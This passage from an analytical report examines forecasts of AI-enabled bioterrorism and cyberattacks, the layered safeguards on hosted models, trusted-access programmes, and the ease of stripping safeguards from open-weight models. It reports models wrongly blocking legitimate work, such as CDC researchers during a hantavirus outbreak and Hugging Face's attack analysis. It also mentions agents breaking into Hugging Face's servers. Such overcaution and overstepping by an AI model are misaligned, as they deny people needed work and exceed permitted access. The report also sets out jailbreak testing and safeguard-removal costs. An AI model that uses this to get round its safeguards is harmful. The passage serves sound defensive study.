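This small change seems reasonable, because a trial of novices bears on only part of the risk. Respondents also estimated the yearly risk given hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each extra percentage point of novice success thus adds a little over 0.02 percentage points of risk, and a rough extrapolation to zero success leaves about 0.2%. Respondents apparently attributed most of the present risk to something other than novices with chatbots, such as accidents, trained people or states.

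The 2025 survey gives almost the same rate. Moving from the baseline to a world where half of non-experts can make influenza virus added 0.95 points, or about 0.02 points for each extra percentage point of non-experts. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and a simple mathematical model. It estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and to design worrying attack plans, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is 0.085 points for each extra percentage point of graduates, about four times the rate from the surveys, even though the estimate leaves out accidents and organised groups.

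The added assumption about attack plans must explain part of the difference. The model's results also depend heavily on its inputs, since the online summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead gives an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, with high uncertainty.

After learning the 2025 result, FRI's respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Three-quarters of them put the 2026 figure at 7.5% or below. They agreed much more closely than before, but they had seen one another's forecasts, and people can converge on a wrong answer. They now expect slow progress, as the experts wrongly did for the virology test. The 7% forecast looks rather low given the later finding that 2026 models avoid several of the errors that misled novices in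 the cloning task.

Other forecasters have been too bold. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post, gave late 2025 as its median date for models that could support novices in acquiring and using biological weapons. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit, but the forecast is hard to check despite its exact date, because whether it came true depends on what "support" means.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

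Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) end *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* with nine predictions, intended to be falsifiable, about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may happen. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper on 15 October. In a pre-mortem, people imagine something has gone wrong and work out what would have caused it. This one considers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack.

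In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper said he expects the model used in a major attack to be either an open-weight one or a hosted one with poor safeguards. An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that also appear in some AI laws. He thinks developers of hosted models already have the tools to prevent most misuse, including filters and monitoring of suspicious users, so an attack through such a model would probably mean that its developer had not used them all.

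Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Someone could accept both this and FRI's yearly chance of 0.3%, because the two estimates concern very different events. FRI's threshold for deaths is 2,000 times higher than Casper's for deaths or serious injuries, and the Belfer paper includes cyberattacks.

Casper's prediction about models would be difficult to prove wrong. It rules out only a hosted model with good safeguards, and after an attack almost any safeguard that failed will look poor. The test would be stronger if someone outside the companies rated their safeguards beforehand. The prediction is still useful in practice because it directs attention to the least protected capable model instead of the most capable one.

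The definition also leaves out cases that matter here. Most cybercriminals with few resources want money, so an extortion campaign might cause $1 billion in damage without counting as terrorism. A bombing planned with a chatbot would not count either, because it is not a cyber, biological or chemical attack. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Antonia Juelich, a co-author of Casper's who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that known terrorist uses of AI have not yet reached the threshold of mass-casualty attacks.

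### Forecasts about cyberattacks

Cyber misuse seems to have no equivalent of FRI's surveys, which define an event, estimate its probability and include a comparison with a trial. *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* (Helgeland et al.) uses foresight methods, which draw on expert opinion and written sources to describe plausible futures. These descriptions can help a company prepare, but nobody can score them as right or wrong.

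The State of AI Report, an investor's review of the field, predicted in 2025 that an AI-related security incident would be severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. Whether they convene depends on how politicians respond, however, and a very large number of small thefts could do more damage than one dramatic incident without causing an emergency session.

Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* reports that many cybersecurity professionals regard a major AI-driven catastrophe as a matter of "when, not if". Its examples include a 26-year-old who allegedly hacked several South Korean banks with an open-source AI tool and Claude Code, but it acknowledges that no such attack has yet brought down a cornerstone institution. The prediction can't be proven false because it sets no date and no threshold for what counts as a catastrophe,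 so it is better evidence of these professionals' concern than of the likelihood of a catastrophe.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that models at the level of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might already be enough for large attacks on important infrastructure or companies. He said open-weight models have been about six months behind, so one with the same cyber abilities might appear around Christmas 2026. Testers can check this forecast by running the same cyber tests on new open-weight models. Casper was less certain about biology, where there has been less open research and no major incident so far.

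### How far to trust the numbers

Experts have erred in opposite directions on two forecasts that researchers could check. They expected models to match virologists on a test at least five years later than they did, and they expected novices using those models to do about five times better in a laboratory than the novices actually did. Raising or lowering every estimate of risk would be the wrong correction, because a forecaster who overestimated what novices could do may still underestimate the next model.

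The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and both groups thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, according to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as probably the best in existence for biological catastrophe, but notes that the two groups disagreed substantially. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions with frequent feedback, whereas even 50 years without a huge epidemic would do little to show which estimate of the risk was better. The chance of seeing none in that time would be 86% if the true yearly risk were 0.3%, and still 47% if it were 1.5%.

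Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to seemingly precise probabilities of AI catastrophe and recommends examining the pathways and assumptions behind them. That advice is good, and it is compatible with giving numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives a verbal estimate that more conflict among smaller powers is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly through AI-assisted planning. It describes the effect as especially uncertain for biology. This wording avoids false precision, but someone deciding how much to spend needs to know whether "likely to increase" means a rise from, say, 0.3% to 0.31% or to 3%.

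FRI's figures are therefore most useful for checking whether a decision depends on them. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, a 0.3% yearly chance means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance means at least 1,500. A safeguard worth adopting at the lower figure is worth adopting whether or not the higher one is correct. If a safeguard is worthwhile only at 1.5%, the forecasts are too weak to justify it by themselves.

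## Refusals, classifiers and monitoring on hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can layer several safeguards against dangerous answers: training the model to refuse, running classifiers on the conversation, checking the model's internal activity, reviewing what an account does over time, and banning people who break the rules.

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a model's safeguards fail. Some jailbreaks work for only a question or two, but a universal jailbreak works for most harmful questions in a subject, which makes it much more useful for a long project.

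### What each layer can catch

| Layer | What it examines | What it can catch that other layers may miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The current conversation | Harmful requests in subjects that no classifier covers | Disguised requests |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Harmful answers from a model that a user has already tricked | Subjects outside their training |
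| Internal probes | The model's calculations as it writes | Harmful content behind innocent wording | False alarms about ordinary science |
| Account review | Many conversations, and how the user reached the service | Harmless-looking requests that add up to a dangerous project | Often comes after the model has answered |
| Bans and shared intelligence | People the developer has already identified | The same people on another company's service | New accounts and stolen ones |

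In refusal training, the developer gives the model many examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The model then refuses without needing a separate check, and it can also refuse harmful requests that nobody anticipated. But the developer also trains the model to be helpful, and a jailbreak can exploit the conflict between helping and refusing. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without classifiers. Those attempts were designed to defeat the model, so the figure may not apply to plainly worded harmful requests.

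More capable models are not reliably harder to trick. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a science exam with how often attacks on them succeeded, the scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them.

A classifier is separate from the main model, so a request that gets past one may not get past the other. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. For example, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The newer classifiers check an answer while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham,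 Wei and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI also checks in two steps. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and one that uses more compute then examines those.

Internal probes use the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A linear probe turns them into an estimated probability that the conversation is harmful:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

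Anthropic argues that users can control their wording much more easily than a model's internal activity. A probe that reads this activity might therefore catch a request whose wording hides its purpose. However, in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

All three layers work on one conversation at a time. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a biology request can look legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project. Someone has to look at the account as a whole to notice the danger.

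Anthropic detected two of its five biological cases in different ways. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that a classifier flagged a grant application about changing the chikungunya virus. Another application, about orthopoxviruses, raised no alarm at first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, the company noticed it because the user had reached Claude through a reselling service.

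Account review also depends on the developer keeping records. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the same people repeatedly tried to return through services that retain no data. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic as saying that safe access to such material will require "account and institutional signals" as well as data retention. Requiring retention puts safety in conflict with privacy, since a hospital or drug company may have good reasons to want no record of its conversations.

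A ban works only if the developer can connect an account to a person. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account in such a case cuts off the company, and the thief can switch to another stolen key. Sharing information with authorities and other developers makes it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere, but only if the recipients can recognise the same person.

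Leong reports that Anthropic restricted some suspicious users to older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, instead of banning them. This limits the help they can get, but the older models may also have weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic ran real-time classifiers on its stronger models but relied on less extensive measures, such as refusal training, for Sonnet 4. Moving a user to Sonnet 4 makes sense only if the drop in capability outweighs the weaker protection.

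### Why most alarms are false

Because nearly all conversations with a model are harmless, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

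Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is harmful. Suppose a second check examines only the flagged conversations. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- True alarms: 95 × 0.95 ≈ 90
- False alarms: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Almost half of the remaining alarms are genuine. If a human reviewer needs five minutes for each one, review time falls from about 840 hours to 16. However, about ten harmful conversations go undetected instead of five.

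This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If both tend to mistake vaccine research for weapons research, the second check will confirm many of the first check's false alarms. If it passed on 20% of them instead of 1%, reviewers would have to find the 90 harmful conversations among about 2,000 harmless ones.

Shared errors cause a different problem when either of two layers can block a conversation by itself. Two independent layers that each miss 5% of harmful conversations would together miss only 0.25%. If both layers missed the same conversations, they would together still miss 5%. A person who finds a jailbreak that gets past both layers can reuse it, so an average catch rate is a poor guide to how often that person will succeed.

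Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely about jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. A probe is therefore more useful as a second check than another classifier of the same kind. But the researchers trained the probe and the classifier on the same kinds of examples, so the two systems' errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on how it responds to them. A wrongly blocked question is usually a nuisance, but a wrongful ban could take away a tool someone needs for work, and a mistaken report to the police could do much more harm. It can therefore be reasonable to block an answer even when the alarm is probably false, but it would be unreasonable to ban someone on the same evidence.

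If each harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a scientist who has 1,000 of them in a year has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Banning people after a single alarm would eventually remove most of the heaviest legitimate users. Reviewing accounts for repeated alarms can work better. A classifier with only a 30% chance of catching each harmful conversation would flag, on average, six of a malicious user's 20 harmful conversations, but only one of the scientist's 1,000. The contrast would be smaller in practice, because a biologist who asks about the same virus every day may set off the same false alarm every time.

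### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic offered a reward for breaking the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

Further testing exposed weaknesses in judging requests and answers separately, as this system did. An answer can look harmless by itself but clearly harmful next to the request. Anthropic therefore switched to an "exchange" classifier, which judges the two together, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

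In the final 2026 version, a probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to an exchange classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Because escalation alone doesn't block anyone, Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users.

Anthropic tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, in a "shadow deployment", where the classifiers run but do not affect what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, 10 million exchanges would lead to about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, as in the invented example, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

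Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They paid testers to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked for more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
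|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, both with classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. A developer is more likely to protect all its models, and to keep protecting them, if doing so is cheap.

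The evidence that security improved is weaker than it looks in the table. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the system had been as vulnerable as the first design, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in other ways, including the model being protected and, for some designs, the questions and rewards.

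Nobody in the final test found a universal jailbreak that worked for all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of effort. Nobody found one for the third design either when Anthropic tested it through its reward programme, but experts outside the programme later found some. The final system's result is therefore good evidence that breaking it takes a lot of work, but not that it is unbreakable.

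The size of the reduction in refusals also depends on which version is the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original design to 0.05% with the final system. But a later version of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

Classifiers can hinder attackers even when a jailbreak works, because the attacker may have to make requests so awkwardly that the model performs worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult multiple-choice science exam. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with another, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that an attacker might find one that reduces performance even less.

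### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, so the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. They took about 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests from one model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

That is a big improvement, but the comparison covers only two models. The institute found that some other recent models were still vulnerable to simple, widely available jailbreaks. Protection also varies by subject within the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

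Cyber protection may have improved since then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the tests covered different models and perhaps different kinds of request.

Other testers seem to have succeeded much more easily. Researchers at the technology company Cisco got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends. However, getting one dangerous answer is much easier than finding a method that works reliably across a subject, so a safeguard that fails Cisco's test could still make a long project very difficult.

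*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and the costs differed by more than a hundredfold across the four models. If $14,000 is the top of that range, the cheapest model cost less than $140 to break.

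These figures measure whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use the answers. AISI notes the same limitation in its own tests, which do not check whether an answer is accurate or easy enough for a beginner to follow.

### The cost to legitimate users

An average refusal rate of 0.05% means that one request in 2,000 is refused, but the refusals fall mostly on people who work with dangerous subjects. If 1% of requests were about biology and all the refusals came from that group, biologists would have 5% of their requests refused. The rate would probably be even higher for those working on dangerous viruses.

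The consequences of a false alarm vary by product. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, a flagged request normally goes to a less capable model, although users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. This fallback is less frustrating than a flat refusal, but a researcher may still get a worse answer to a question for which they wanted the best model.

Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for such blocks in most other categories, and explains that biology is among those with the fewest false positives. Charging is a reasonable way to make repeated attempts more expensive, but it also means that some biologists pay for legitimate requests that were blocked by mistake.

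On 7 August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biological safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users will probably notice the difference most when they ask everyday questions about health and education, such as what a laboratory result means.

An 85% reduction suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. It does not show how many harmful requests the new version misses, and a developer could achieve the same reduction by blocking less. The change may have helped virologists little, since Leong wrote a month later that Fable 5 rejected dual-use biological questions entirely.

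In the most troubling example, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends, which relays the story from the Wall Street Journal, does not report how much time the researchers lost or whether the delay affected anyone's health.

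Even so, the case shows that a safeguard against epidemics can hinder people trying to contain one. A refusal rate averaged over an otherwise quiet year would barely reflect the problem, because people need the answers mostly during a few urgent weeks. Exemptions for vetted users could help if researchers have them before an outbreak begins.

OpenAI has had the opposite problem. ChatGPT gave detailed answers to some of the hundreds of people who asked it about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI's executives were reluctant to let it refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on it. A looser setting would have avoided the CDC's problem, and a stricter one would have stopped more of ChatGPT's detailed answers. Better classifiers can reduce both mistaken refusals and dangerous answers, but no setting of a given classifier can eliminate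 both.

### Do safeguards stop the least skilled first?

Safeguards that experts can defeat may still stop most low-resource actors. AISI needed more than seven hours to break the better protected of the two models it tested, and expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. Few petty criminals have $14,000 to spend on finding a jailbreak, and many people would give up before spending that much. Refusals slowed some participants in RAND's cyber trial.

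A jailbreak that makes the model less accurate also hinders unskilled users the most, because they are the least able to notice its mistakes. As a rough illustration based on the exam scores, if someone needed five correct answers in a row, a model that is right 74% of the time would supply them in 22% of cases, and one that is right 49% of the time would do so in only 3%.

However, only one person has to find a jailbreak before others can use it. AISI broke the weaker model in 10 minutes because somebody had already made the vulnerability public. Organised groups can also divide the work, as Boko Haram did by having trained members question the models for everyone else.

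Suppose 1,000 people want forbidden help and 1% of them can find a jailbreak on their own. Those ten people will get the help. If one of them publishes the method and 30% of the remaining 990 use it before the developer fixes the weakness, another 297 will get help, for a total of 307.

Making the safeguards twice as hard to break would barely change that total once someone had published a method. Five people would find a jailbreak instead of ten, but the total would still be about 304. If instead the developer fixed the weakness fast enough that only 3% of the others used it, the total would fall to about 40. Stronger safeguards still help by making it less likely that anyone finds a jailbreak to publish.

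On a hosted model, the developer can fix a jailbreak for every user at once. Anthropic searches for widely available universal jailbreaks and has a process for responding to them quickly. People who find a valuable jailbreak have a reason to keep it secret, because publishing it makes a fix more likely. How long a public jailbreak keeps working therefore matters at least as much as how long an expert needs to find one, but developers publish far more about how long experts need.

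Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need advice over weeks or months. A jailbreak would have to keep working throughout that time, and the developer would have many chances to notice the account. In cyber, agents completed each of RAND's simulated attacks in under an hour, so even a jailbreak that lasts a day could be enough. The argument that safeguards stop low-resource actors first is therefore much stronger for biology than for cyber. Within biology, it is weakest for a trained person with a single gap in their knowledge, who may need only one or two good answers.

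Users can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable and widely used models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability before attackers can easily use it. FAR.AI's results suggest that this buffer could be short. Once a model that costs under $140 to break can do the same work as one that costs $14,000 to break, the stronger safeguards no longer protect against an attacker who is willing to switch models.

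## Who is given access, and models anyone can download

Strict safeguards on a hosted model also hinder the work of virologists and security engineers. Trusted access programmes try to avoid this by keeping the strict settings for the public and loosening them for people the developer has vetted. These programmes depend on the developer's control over the model, and a developer gives up that control if it lets anyone download the weights.

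### How vetting works for cyber

OpenAI started its cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary use:

| Level | Who can have it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with standard safeguards |
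| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on general models, including Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malicious software. Red also covers penetration testing, in which a tester, with the owner's permission, attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

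OpenAI requires individuals who apply for Blue to be adults with a paid plan. They first set up at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key (a small device that confirms who is signing in), and then verify their identity. OpenAI also considers what they want to do, how risky it is and whether their work would strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Organisations describe their security expertise and the defensive work they plan to do. Neither passing the checks nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval.

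After approval, the safeguards loosen only when an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or projects. On the newest models, the user also has to switch it on for the request. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Without the ban on customer products, anyone using an approved company's public chatbot could get answers meant for vetted staff.

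### Vetting in biology

OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model, to selected business customers in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company limited access to organisations that worked to improve human health, did legitimate research and had strong security and governance. In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

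A related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, funds access for people building defences against epidemics. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from researchers, public health teams and other organisations for work such as modelling the spread of disease, detecting outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures. Selected government partners can also take part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

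Checking someone's purpose is harder in biology than in cyber. A penetration tester can show written permission from a network's owner, which an attacker normally can't. Biologists have no equivalent document for a virus, so the developer has to judge whether the research is legitimate, and even honest research may produce something dangerous. The developer therefore relies more on the reputation of the applicant's institution, which favours large and well-known laboratories.

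### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. When a request on Fable 5 was flagged, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 users got the full model's answers on cybersecurity. They got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, and Anthropic consulted the US government about admitting more users.

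Anthropic also planned a separate programme for biologists, who would use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. This design is sensible because the cyber safeguards still apply if Anthropic admits the wrong person or a thief takes over an account. It also makes vetting easier, because a reviewer who knows virology doesn't have to decide whether the applicant can be trusted with hacking tools.

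For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic keeps business customers' conversations for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's platform. These records support account review. Anthropic says it uses the data only for safety, does not train models on it, and logs every time an employee looks at it.

Thirty days is long enough to cover a cyberattack that an agent can complete in an hour, but it may be too short to cover a biological project, in which someone could ask questions months apart. Anthropic deletes the data on time in "almost all cases", so it must sometimes keep records for longer. But if nothing in a project's first month was flagged, Anthropic would probably not have a complete record of it.

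### Stolen keys

Under trusted access, a criminal who steals an approved user's account gets everything the vetting was meant to protect. The danger is real, since the hacktivist who attacked European organisations used keys stolen from paying customers. Vetting may even make theft more attractive, because thieves then know which accounts are worth stealing.

OpenAI reduces this risk by disabling passwords on Daybreak users' accounts and requiring a physical key, so a thief can't sign in with only a password. The company gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the requirement.

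Physical keys do less to protect API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model without anyone signing in. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has listed in advance. A stolen API key then won't work from the thief's own computer, although it could still work for someone who has broken into the customer's network. Unskilled thieves, the people this objection is usually about, are much less likely to manage that, so these measures should work best against them.

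### Insiders

An insider passes the checks honestly and later misuses the access. Confirming who someone is does little to predict what they will want in two years' time. If the US Department of Justice was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, their sender worked in a government biodefence laboratory, and a vetting programme for biologists would very likely have admitted him.

The usual reply is that vetted people know the developer can trace requests to them, which should deter some of them and gives investigators somewhere to start. But deterrence works poorly on someone who expects to die or doesn't mind being caught, and an expert can make a dangerous request look like ordinary work. Companies can limit the damage by giving access only to staff who need it, as OpenAI's controls allow.

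The insider risk from low-resource actors is limited because most of them have no laboratory or security team to vouch for them, so they are unlikely to be given access. A trained person with one gap in their knowledge is a more serious concern, since they may already work for an eligible organisation.

### Who gets left out

Stricter vetting also turns away more honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are malicious. A lenient check that rejects half of the malicious applicants and 1% of the honest ones would admit five malicious people and turn away about 100 honest ones. A strict check that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 20% of the honest ones would admit only one malicious person but turn away about 2,000 honest ones.

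These losses would be uneven. A two-person laboratory may have good scientists but no compliance officer, and so struggle to document its governance, which a hospital or a large security firm can do easily. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent security researcher who tests critical software would have to work through an approved organisation. Researchers in countries that a developer does not serve are even worse off.

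OpenAI has partly addressed this objection by opening GPT-Rosalind worldwide, offering Blue to individuals and paying for some biodefence work. Steph Guerra of RAND cites human genome data as a precedent, because researchers can use it under managed access despite the privacy risks. She argues that developers should define precisely who counts as a legitimate user and then give those people the most powerful tools. A small laboratory could also get access through a university or public health body that vouches for it, though somebody would have to set this up and pay for it.

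The harm from denying legitimate users access is clearest in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to analyse the attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Claude's safeguards wrongly classified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Criminals can also switch to open-weight models when a hosted model refuses their requests.

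### What developers give up when they publish the weights

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that no developer could suspend access to a model that anyone can download.

Trusted access cannot restrict who uses a downloaded model, because the developer cannot check users' identities and has no accounts to suspend. Anyone who runs a copy can also leave out the classifiers. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but users can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected data.

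*The Open-Weight Problem* mentions a partial exception. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through cloud companies, which could monitor requests and close accounts. This helps only if most of these companies do it, because users facing a strict provider can look for a lenient one. They can also run a smaller model at home.

### RAND's test of open-weight models

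In 2026, RAND tested how capable a few open-weight models were in biology and how hard it was to remove their safeguards. Guerra, who led the research, describes their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of the leading models and the removal of their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She concludes that getting a capable open-weight model and removing its refusals is "within reach of many capable actors".

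A "capable actor" is not necessarily a novice, and the study covered few models. But its result agrees with much earlier research. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model from Meta for less than $200 of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers the safeguards of open-weight models much easier to remove than those of hosted ones.

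That review rightly adds that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards. But a low-resource actor doesn't need the skill. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of altered versions, with the safeguards already removed, are available to download. Unlike a published jailbreak for a hosted model, an altered copy keeps working, so the number of people using one could keep rising until everyone who wants one has it.

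Some open-weight models refuse little even before anyone alters them. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test.

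*BioTIER* (2026) compares 52 models on how reliably they refuse dangerous biology questions. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 47.1%, and GLM-5.2 scored 33.4%, which suggests that it does refuse some questions. Most of OpenAI's newer hosted models scored between 65% and 80%. Hosting a model makes good safeguards possible but does not guarantee them. Several hosted models did about as badly as the open-weight ones, including Claude Sonnet 4, one of the older models to which Anthropic moved some suspicious users.

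### How much time access limits can buy

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates this lag at about four months on its general index of capabilities. On AISI's cyber tasks, two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind. SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading models on cyber and biology tasks.

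Limits on a hosted model can delay attackers only for about as long as open-weight models take to match it. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027. Stephen Casper's guess of around Christmas falls in that range. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the same lag would give January to April 2027.

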